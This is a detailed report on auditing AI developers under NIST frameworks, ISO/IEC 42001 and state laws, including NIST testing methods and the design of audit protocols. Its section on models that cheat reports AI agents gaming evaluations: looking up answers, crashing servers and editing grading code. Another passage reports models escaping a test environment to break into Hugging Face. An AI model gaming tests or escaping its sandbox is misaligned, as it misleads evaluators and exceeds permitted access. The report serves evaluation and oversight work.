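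A rival drafter could keep the internal option and still advertise the result as based on NIST's framework. Customers would then see two audits that both carry NIST's name but differ greatly in content.

Even the strict draft covers only whether the assessor was independent and whether the company dealt with the findings. An incompetent assessor could still deliver a report on time that covers every named risk, so buyers of the audit would also need some assurance that the assessor is competent. A full set would also need criteria like these for the other 71 subcategories, or a reason for leaving some out.

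### What an ISO certificate covers

A company can already get its handling of AI risk certified under a different document, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to run some part of its work.

Unlike the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 is worded as a set of requirements. A company "shall" adopt an AI policy, assess risks, consider how its systems may affect people, keep records, run internal audits, have senior managers review the results and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must state which it applies and justify leaving any out. If the company has never run an internal audit, the certifier can record a failure, which the company must correct to get its certificate.

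The standard largely solves the problem of vague verbs, but the company still sets its own limits by choosing its criteria for acceptable risk.

A certifier auditing the developer worried about biological weapons may check a sample of its records to confirm that staff ran the required test, that the right manager saw the score and that the company followed its own procedure. The certifier does not normally rerun the test, and the standard does not set a score above which a model is too dangerous to release. If the test was too easy or the company's limit too lenient, the developer could follow its procedure and still release a dangerous model.

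The certificate also covers the management system, which changes much more slowly than the models do. These certificates usually last three years, with a lighter check each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one, and it has released several generations of models since. A customer can learn from the certificate that an outsider has looked at how the company organises its AI work, but learns very little about how the latest model behaves. Companies can also limit a certificate to certain products or parts of the business, so a careful buyer would check its scope first.

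ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can still be useful. An auditor could hardly begin if a developer kept no proper records of its tests, and a certifier may catch that problem early. But the certificate covers a company's management system, so if a law accepted it in place of an audit of a model, the model itself could go unassessed.

### How Texas and Colorado have used the framework

Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how state legislatures have begun to point companies towards voluntary documents such as the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. This spares legislators from writing technical rules themselves and gives companies a reason to follow guidance they could otherwise ignore.

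Texas has the clearest example still in force. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The state's attorney general enforces the Act, with penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. The Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*.

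People sometimes describe the Act as protecting any company that follows NIST. The protection is narrower than that. A court may not hold a company liable if the company discovered the violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else who believed that a violation had occurred;
- through testing, including attacks by red-teamers;
- by following guidelines from state agencies;
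- through an internal review, provided that the company "substantially complies" with the most recent Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework for AI.

NIST's work matters only for the last of these. A company doesn't need to have followed any framework if it finds a violation through its own testing. If a company first hears of the violation from the attorney general, it cannot rely on internal review, even if it has followed the profile faithfully. Under a separate part of the Act, it may still avoid a lawsuit by fixing the problem within 60 days of the attorney general's notice.

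The Texas Legislature did not define "substantially complies" or require an outside audit as proof of compliance. If a company claimed to have complied and the attorney general disputed it, a judge would have to decide using a NIST document with no pass mark. Expert witnesses could disagree about compliance just as auditors could. An audit report could help a company make its case, which gives companies a reason to buy audits but also to look for a lenient auditor.

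The defence may not come up often, because most of the Act's bans on private companies depend on what the company intended. The Act expressly provides that a worse outcome for one group is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. Many of the failures a NIST-style review would find, such as a system that gets facts wrong or works badly for some users, would not break this law.

The Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024), as amended, would have given a more general defence to a company that followed a recognised AI risk framework and took specified steps to find and correct violations. Either the law or the attorney general would designate the acceptable frameworks. The resulting Act never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that dropped the defence.

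The new law covers automated tools that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists no defence for companies that follow a framework. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, says that following NIST or ISO/IEC 42001 is still good practice but is "no longer a codified legal defense in Colorado." A company that planned to rely on the defence in the 2024 text has lost that protection.

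Colorado replaced it with more concrete duties. A developer must tell its customers in writing the tool's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it and its known limits. Developers and the businesses that use their tools must keep records for at least three years to show that they complied. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible.

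Colorado's new AI law does not require audits, but its duties would be much easier to check than the AI RMF. An auditor could, for example, confirm whether a developer sent its customers a list of known limits. The audit would also cover less. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the legislature removed the duty to carry out impact assessments, so an auditor would find one only if the company chose to do it.

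The duties are due to start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general's rules were still in draft in October, and the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the final version would arrive only shortly before companies had to follow it. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Illinois could face the same complaint in 2028 if its audit criteria are finished late.

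### The revision that NIST has not finished

The framework auditors would work from may soon change. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) says the plan "encourages" NIST to do this, but NIST listed the revision among its tasks in its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March. In August 2026, a notice above NIST's online copy of the framework still said a revised version was in progress, and version 1.0 remained the current text.

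The instruction covers "misinformation" and "climate change", but neither term appears in the text of AI RMF 1.0. The closest match for climate is Measure 2.12, under which companies assess the environmental impact of training and running their models. The instruction on DEI has a clearer target in the third Govern category, which is about diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. That category also contains a subcategory on who oversees an AI system and what their responsibilities are. This subcategory has nothing to do with DEI, and NIST would presumably want to keep it.

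If NIST removes only those passages, nearly all 72 subcategories will survive, and the framework will be about as hard to audit as it is now. The revision will matter more if NIST reads the instruction broadly. Measure 2.11, for example, is about evaluating fairness and bias. Removing it would make little difference to an audit for biological risk, but someone auditing a hiring program would lose one of the most useful parts of the framework.

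The version number will show how much NIST thinks the framework has changed, since a minor revision would be 1.1 and a major one 2.0. NIST had separately promised to review the framework by 2028, with formal input from the AI community. That review would be a natural time to add firmer criteria, but the Action Plan's instruction is only to remove material.

Any criteria built on the framework should therefore name the version they use. Texas instead ties its defence to the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile. If NIST rewrites the profile, the requirements for the defence will change without a vote in the Texas Legislature. The White House's instruction mentions only the main framework, but NIST may well have to decide whether to revise the profile too, because the profile's 12 risks include harmful bias, environmental impacts and information integrity, which covers misinformation.

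## How does NIST test AI models, and what methods has it published?

NIST's testing centre gives AI models questions and practical tasks, compares their scores with those of other models, and tries to get past their safeguards. It tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements and can download many of the leading Chinese models. NIST has also published guidance on running such tests, and an auditor could use much of it to judge a developer's results. Most of the guidance was still in draft in December 2026.

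### Testing for misuse

The most detailed guidance for developers of powerful models is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025). The institute, now CAISI, released a second draft in January 2025, and NIST has not published a final version. The draft covers deliberate misuse of a model, such as using it to build weapons, attack computers or make sexual images of real people without their consent, but not accidents.

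The institute set seven objectives, from identifying the risks before training to disclosing how the company managed them. For each, it suggested practices and listed records that could show whether a company had followed them.

For example, before a developer worried about biological weapons trains a model, its staff write a "threat profile". The profile covers who might misuse the model, each step that person would have to complete, which steps the model could help with and what harm would result. The staff then estimate the risk that matters under AI 800-1, which is how much the model would add to what the person could already do with a search engine or an older model.

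Before release, staff test whether the model has the dangerous ability. The institute wanted testers to get the best performance they could out of the model by rewriting prompts, giving it software tools or training it further on the task. If a criminal could put in more effort than the testers did, the testers should allow for that when they interpret the result. They can start with automated tests that need few resources and move on to tests that need more if the first results are unclear or worrying.

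Testing the safeguards is a separate job for a red team. The institute recommended choosing people with relevant expertise, independence from the developer and no incentive to fail. They should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If real attackers would have six months and the red team has two weeks, the developer could compensate by giving the team extra access or splitting the task into easier parts.

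An auditor would probably find the lists of records most useful, because they could ask the developer for each record and report any that were missing. After a test of the model's abilities, the developer should be able to provide the tasks, the results, a sample of the data and a description detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. After a red-team exercise, it should have a record of the team's expertise, goal, access, time and success.

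An auditor would find it harder to fail a company for the way it ran the tests. The institute accepted that its practices would not suit every case and that other methods might work as well. It said a company that used other methods should explain why, and the auditor would have to judge the explanation. The institute also admitted that there were few ways to tell whether safeguards would work in real conditions, and that the most realistic tests might be too dangerous or unethical to run.

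### What a benchmark score can show

Many of these tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a defined way of marking the answers. In January 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, released AI 800-2, a draft guide to running benchmarks automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices. Testers first decide what they want to learn and choose a benchmark that measures it, then set up and run the test, then analyse and report the results. The intended readers include third-party evaluators, so an audit firm could follow the guide directly. The comment period closed on 31 March.

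Among other things, the centre wants testers to report how uncertain their scores are and to qualify their claims accordingly, as Executive Gov explains. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 independent questions correctly. The standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance from one set of questions to another, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points

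Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, about 2.5 points. The tester can report that the model's true success rate on questions of this kind is probably between 77.5% and 82.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

The 2.5-point margin also assumes that the questions are independent. If a tester writes ten questions about each of 100 documents, a model that misunderstands a document may get all ten wrong. In the worst case, the 1,000 questions provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. The margin is then nearly 8 points, and a developer that reported 2.5 would overstate the precision of its result.

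AI 800-3, a finished NIST research report from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is its performance on the much larger set of similar questions that someone could have asked. The 2.5-point margin is for generalised accuracy, which an auditor will usually want because criminals won't limit themselves to the questions in the test.

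In the same report, NIST's researchers recommend considering a more complex statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. They tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. It often gave narrower margins of error, but it requires more assumptions about the data. They also found that the difficulty labels on one set of science questions had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models, so an auditor should be wary of a developer's claim that its test is "expert level".

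An average score can also hide how consistent a model is. In the NIST study, a group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and the other about logical arguments. When they repeated a question, they were more likely to get the same result on the table problems than on the logic problems.

This matters a great deal for safeguards. Suppose a test makes each of 100 dangerous requests once, and a model refuses 83 of them. The model might always refuse those same 83, or it might refuse any given request 83% of the time, and the test would not show which. In the second case, someone who made the same request ten times would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one answer, if each attempt were independent.

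Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented NIST with the researchers' own findings on the reliability of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that can use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps.

Other governments are working on the same methods. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor founded an international network of testing bodies, which now has members from nine countries and the European Union. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced a first list of practices the members agreed on and questions they had not settled. A longer guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) followed in July. It includes advice on writing and debugging the code for a test, and on experiments to find how to get the best performance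 from a model. An auditor working for a multinational developer would benefit if governments settled on one method, because the company could use the same test results in several countries.

### Measuring how much a model helps a person

On 24 November 2026 NIST released SP 2400-801, a first draft on how to evaluate "uplift", with comments due by 22 February 2027. Uplift is testers' term for the improvement in a person's performance from using a model. A model that answers questions about viruses well may still give little uplift to a beginner in a laboratory, who can misunderstand the answers or spill the sample.

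The strongest way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, like those used to test new drugs. Researchers randomly assign some people to work with the AI model and others to work without it, often with ordinary internet access, then compare how many in each group complete the task.

These trials need a lot of people. If 10% of people can do the task without AI, AI would have to raise that by about 18 percentage points for a trial with 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. That means about 7 or 8 people succeeding without AI and 21 with it.

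If *p* is the success rate without AI and *q* the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detection. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the required sample size grows quickly as the effect gets smaller.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
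|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | about 30 |
| 10% | 28% | about 75 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 700 |

A model that raised people's success rate at making a pathogen from 10% to 20% would be a serious worry, but a trial with 75 people in each group would miss that effect about 60% of the time.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of almost exactly this size in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, about half with help from AI models and half with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

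The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped. Only nine people in total completed the core tasks. By a standard calculation, the results fit any change in the success rate from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7, which would roughly double it. In one of the individual tasks, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the others, but chance could plausibly explain that gap. The models were also from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

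After a trial like this, a developer could honestly report that it found no significant uplift. A smaller trial would cost less and be even more likely to produce that reassuring result. An auditor therefore needs to ask how large an effect the trial could have detected, and whether the developer chose the number of participants before seeing the results.

### Attackers, and models that cheat

Testers also need common names for the attacks they try. If one developer reported that its agent resisted "prompt injection" and another that its agent resisted "hijacking", a reader could not tell whether they had run the same test. Both developers might have tested whether the agent would obey instructions that an attacker had hidden in an email.

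NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of such attacks, SP 2400-102, on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. It groups them by the type of machine learning, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge of the system. It also describes defences and their difficulties. The draft concentrates on agents, while the edition NIST finished in March 2025 covers AI systems more generally. The catalogue has an index that an auditor could use to check which attacks a developer had left out, but it doesn't include a test procedure.

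Models can also undermine a test by finding a way to score well without doing the task as the tester intended. Hamin and Edelman described this problem in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on CAISI's blog in late 2025. CAISI said it had built an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating. In some hacking tests, models had looked up published solutions on the internet. In others, they had crashed a server instead of exploiting the flaw that the testers wanted them to find.

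Other testers had found similar behavior. NIST cites the evaluator METR, which saw models change the code that graded their work. The AI company Scale AI found that models were looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked a website that hosted many of the answers, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more.

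The centre counts any solution that goes against the tester's intention as cheating, whether or not the model broke a written rule or could have known better. This makes sense for measurement, because if a model solves a hacking problem by finding the answer online, its score shows little about whether it can hack. Counting such solutions as successes would also make a model that follows the spirit of the instructions look worse than one that doesn't.

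In a blog post, CAISI advises reading the records of what the model did, with help from AI tools if there are too many, closing loopholes, putting clear rules in the prompt, and agreeing for each benchmark on which tools a model may use. Because this advice is only in a blog post, NIST has no draft to finalise. An auditor could still apply it by asking for the full records of a test and reading a random sample, since a developer's published summary score would not show that the model had cheated.

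### What the centre has tested

The centre signed its first two agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release.

The centre's report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows what it does with a model. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026 with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The centre finished its assessment 22 days later. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, but about six months behind the leading American models overall. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

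| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacking a browser's code through known flaws | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
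| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, so the 95% margins of error are about twice as large. GLM-5.2's half-point lead over Opus 4.8 on the science questions is within the margin of error, but its deficit on ExploitBench is far too large to be chance.

PortBench is the centre's own test, and its questions are private, so developers can't have trained their models on them. Z.ai had said its model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. On PortBench, the centre found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6, which an auditor relying on the company's figures would have missed.

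The centre's results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers used known tricks to get round its training. But it did not refuse any of ten tasks that required building a working attack on software. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often and in more detail than the American models did. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked against it. The centre noted that anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

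The report also shows how much the set-up affects a score. Z.ai recommends a particular prompt for mathematics problems, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The centre's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in the prompts, the supporting software and the amount of text the models are allowed to produce. If an audit criterion set a limit on a score without specifying these details, a developer could get under the limit just by changing the prompt.

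The centre tested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with their outer layer of safeguards switched off to measure how dangerous the models could be. The public cannot get those versions, so the companies presumably provided them. A private auditor would also need the companies to provide them.

Most of the centre's published reports on individual models cover Chinese ones, with American models for comparison. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that this model, released by Moonshot AI in November 2025, was the most capable from China but behind the leading American models. In July 2026 the centre worked with its British counterpart on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which covers a later Moonshot model.

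It is unclear how much more the centre will publish. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on what leading models could do. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments came out the following month. By November, the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. Its officials had also begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026).

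The draft guide to uplift appeared about two weeks after that story, so the centre has at least continued to publish guidance. But an auditor in Illinois cannot count on finding a government report about the American model they have to audit. They would have to ask the developer for any results the centre had shared with it, and the developer might show only the favourable ones.

### Hidden questions and custom tests

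Another part of NIST started a more open testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation, on 27 July 2026, which Bennet (2026) describes in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. An organisation with its own data gives NIST a task and a set of examples, and developers submit models for NIST to test on them. The developers never see the data, so they can't train on it, and every model gets the same questions and marking. The results show the organisation how the best models handle its task, and developers how their models compare.

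The programme is voluntary and begins with only three tasks, in which models analyse images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add a few more tasks and models in the second of four phases and many more in the third. None of the first three tasks tests for catastrophic risk. But hidden test data would be very useful in an audit, because a developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model to pass.

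An auditor who tests a capable agent has to secure the test environment as well as keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that the launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's platform, which hosts AI models and benchmarks.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released as a draft in August, introduces a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method starts from an organisation's goals and ends with a set of "events", like those of a decathlon. A hospital could use it to design tests for a system that summarises patients' notes. It is less suitable for comparing developers, because each would take a different test designed around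 its own goals.

### The classified test

Besides voluntary early access to models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added a classified test of the models' cyber abilities, under the security agencies. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, companies may use the test to assess their own models. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for the government and companies to find and fix software flaws together.

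NIST's centre is still responsible for unclassified evaluations, so the government could have two sets of results for the same model, and a private auditor would need a security clearance to see one of them.

There are some good reasons to keep tests secret. A detailed test of a model's ability to attack power stations, for example, would help attackers. But the government has also withheld information about the testing process. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the process remained confidential. In September, the White House reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the voluntary framework. The White House later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses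 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The NSA's director sets the threshold for which models the framework covers. That threshold only determines which models the government wants to see early, and developers can still release models above it. An auditor therefore could not treat it as a limit on acceptable risk.

### A proof about security, and the yearly audit

All these tests measure a model at one point in time. On 9 June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

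Gödel proved in 1931 that no workable, consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic. Adding one of the unprovable truths as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the larger set has another true statement that it can't prove.

By analogy, some attack will get through any fixed set of safeguards, however carefully a developer designs it, and after the developer blocks that attack there will be another. On this reasoning, a developer can't test a model once, fix every flaw found and declare the model permanently secure.

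This is awkward for a yearly audit. Suppose an auditor examines a developer every January, and the developer releases new models in March and August. By December, customers may be relying on a report about a model the developer no longer sells. Even if the developer released nothing new, someone might find a way past the audited model's safeguards the week after the audit.

A proof that a weakness exists doesn't show how hard it is to find or how much harm it would do. Safeguards can be worth using even if none is unbreakable. An auditor can still check whether a developer's safeguards stop all the known attacks, and many safeguards don't.

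The proof is a better argument for changing what the yearly audit covers. The auditor could check whether the developer had looked for new attacks throughout the year, how long it had taken to fix the ones it found, and whether it had retested the model after each important change. These checks cover the company's conduct over twelve months and can be made from its records, so a yearly visit would be often enough. A new model would still have to be tested before its release, whenever it was ready.

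### No limit on what is acceptable

Suppose a developer runs an uplift trial and finds that 28% of people can complete a dangerous task with its model, compared with 10% without it. An auditor could use NIST's guidance to judge much about the trial's soundness, but not to judge whether the company should have released the model.

In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to consider a risk in light of their own "organizational risk tolerances", which may reflect the law. The company therefore sets the limit on acceptable risk, as it does under the AI RMF. NIST's benchmark guide ends with how to analyse and report results. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI called the model's safeguards and security "mixed" but did not judge whether Z.ai should have released it.

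NTIA's 2024 report left such limits to laws and regulations. Whoever sets them will need NIST's statistical methods to do so properly. A limit of 5%, for example, is incomplete unless it specifies how to treat the margin of error.

If a model gives a useful answer to 4 dangerous requests out of 100, its true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 10%. If the highest rate allowed is between 4% and 10%, the developer passes when the auditor compares only the score with that limit, but fails when the whole range has to be below it. The developer could narrow the range by testing more requests, but NIST has not said how narrow it should be.

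## What would an AI audit protocol have to contain?

An audit protocol has to specify eight things before the audit starts: what is being audited, the criteria, the auditor's access, the evidence, how serious a failing must be to count, how confident the auditor must be, what goes into the report, and when to repeat the audit. If the protocol leaves one of these open, the auditor and the developer will settle it between themselves, and people who rely on the report may never learn how.

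On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord that calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check their safety controls, but it doesn't define who may do the work or what independence requires. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, as Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*. The point holds even though Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and might gain from stricter rules.

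Suppose a developer promises in its frontier AI framework that before it releases a new model, it will test the model's cyber capability, meaning its ability to break into computer systems. Over the past year, the developer has released eight new models and made 640 updates to models already in use. An auditor is now checking whether it kept its promise.

### Three questions an audit may answer

The auditor could ask whether the developer follows its framework, whether the framework is adequate, or whether a particular model is safe enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) separates the first two questions. A compliance review checks whether a company does what its framework says, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough for the risks.

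| Question | Criteria | Main evidence | In the cyber example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer follow its framework? | The developer's own promises | Test records, release dates, decision logs, interviews | Did it test all eight models before release? |
| Is the framework adequate? | An outside standard for a good framework | The developer's threat profiles and test methods, and its past incidents | Would the test reveal that a model could break into a hospital's network? |
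| Is the model safe enough? | A limit on risk that someone other than the developer has set | The auditor's own tests of the model and its safeguards | Should the developer have released this model? |

A developer can easily keep a promise to test every model without finding out whether the models are dangerous. A quiz on computer terminology, for example, would satisfy the promise but show almost nothing about whether a model can break into a network. The developer would also break its promise by forgetting to test a small translation model, even though that model is probably harmless.

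Whether a developer followed its own framework is the easiest question to audit, but the answer is only as useful as the framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

An adequacy audit needs criteria to compare the framework with. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) could supply a starting list, since it has headings on qualified testing teams, adequate resources for testing and updates to safety reports. An audit of whether the model is safe enough needs a limit on acceptable risk, which NIST and NTIA have left others to set.

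The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes three jobs for outside assessors. In confirmation, they examine how the developer did its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow. In robustness work, they test the developer's safety claims with different methods. In supplementation, they lend the developer expertise or extra staff for its own tests. Supplementation may well improve the tests, but it isn't an audit, and someone who helped run a test would be a poor choice to audit it later.

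The protocol should state the question the audit answers, and the audit report should repeat it on the first page. The annual audit in Illinois, for example, is about compliance with the law's own requirements, but a customer who hears that a developer "passed its audit" will probably assume that its models are safe.

### A model, a product or a company

If a protocol only requires an audit of "the model", the developer will probably offer its best-behaved one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call the resulting mistake an abstraction error: the auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. They describe four ways to make it:

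- The auditor checks the flagship model and misses a riskier one, such as an internal research model with wider permissions.
- The auditor tests one set-up, and the developer later changes the filters, tools or instructions around the model.
- The parts are safe separately but not together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when it works as an agent.
- The public product is well defended, but the company stores the model itself on poorly protected servers, where a thief could copy it and run it without the safeguards.

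For these reasons, they argue that an auditor should focus on the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. An audit limited to released products would not have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems, because they did so during internal testing.

A wider audit costs more and takes longer, and its findings can be vaguer, but a narrow one can achieve very little. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. CDT has set out eight factors it thinks effective assessment requires, and warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

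For the cyber promise, a sensible object to audit would be the developer's release process, covering all eight models, all 640 updates and any versions customised for particular clients. The developer only promised tests before release, so a compliance auditor could not fail it for using an untested model internally, though an adequacy auditor could criticise the promise for leaving internal use out.

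The protocol also has to specify which version of the developer's safety framework the auditor should use. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines undisclosed changes to these frameworks. If a developer softened its cyber promise in June without announcing it, an auditor who downloaded the framework in December would judge the whole year by the softer text. The auditor should collect every version in force during the year and judge each release by the version in force on its release date.

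### Criteria an auditor can apply

Developers often word their promises so loosely that it is hard to break them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes several about outside testing, including Anthropic's promise of evaluations by external parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". An auditor who found no outside tests could not easily say that either company had broken its promise.

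Disputes over wording have already arisen. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI responded to one complaint by calling its own framework "ambiguous". It said that some safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the same text clear. Nobody was responsible for settling the disagreement before the model's release.

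Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to turn such promises into criteria. The auditor can grade each promise as written, which is cheap and easy to follow but depends heavily on the auditor's opinion. The company can break each promise into controls, which are specific actions that an auditor can mark yes or no, such as a quarterly review of threats. Or the auditor can rate the maturity of each of the company's processes, often on five levels from improvised to excellent, and compare the rating with a target level.

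*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a working protocol that consists of a maturity scale, a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each of those people, and a report template. Kim and colleagues tried it on two real systems. A maturity scale is good at showing a company what to improve, but "level 3" is harder for a customer or regulator to act on than a missed test.

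For the cyber promise, controls work better, because the important terms can be defined fairly exactly:

- **New model:** any version with changed weights, the numbers a model learns in training, or with a new tool that lets it run code or use a network. For every other update, staff must record why it needs no test.
- **Test:** a fixed set of hacking tasks, which staff run with the model's safeguards off and with enough effort to get its best performance.
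- **Before release:** the executive who approves the release has the results before anyone outside the company can use the model.

Whoever writes these definitions has a lot of power over the result. Homewood and colleagues would let the company, or a firm it hires, design the controls before the review. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria instead of checking the company's. The company knows its systems better, but it has a reason to choose controls it already meets. One compromise would let the company draft the controls and require the auditor to publish any it thought too weak.

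### How much access the auditor needs

If the protocol doesn't specify access, the developer decides what the auditor may see, as largely happened in the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Charnock and colleagues add that the researchers had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

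Deeper access to a model, which auditors usually ask for, helps more with some questions than with others. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit and varied how much of the model's inner workings the auditor could see, the number of queries and the computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than seeing the inner workings when the auditor was measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Seeing the inner workings was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the answer to one query as the answer to another. For detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit came from seeing one internal layer of the model's calculations.

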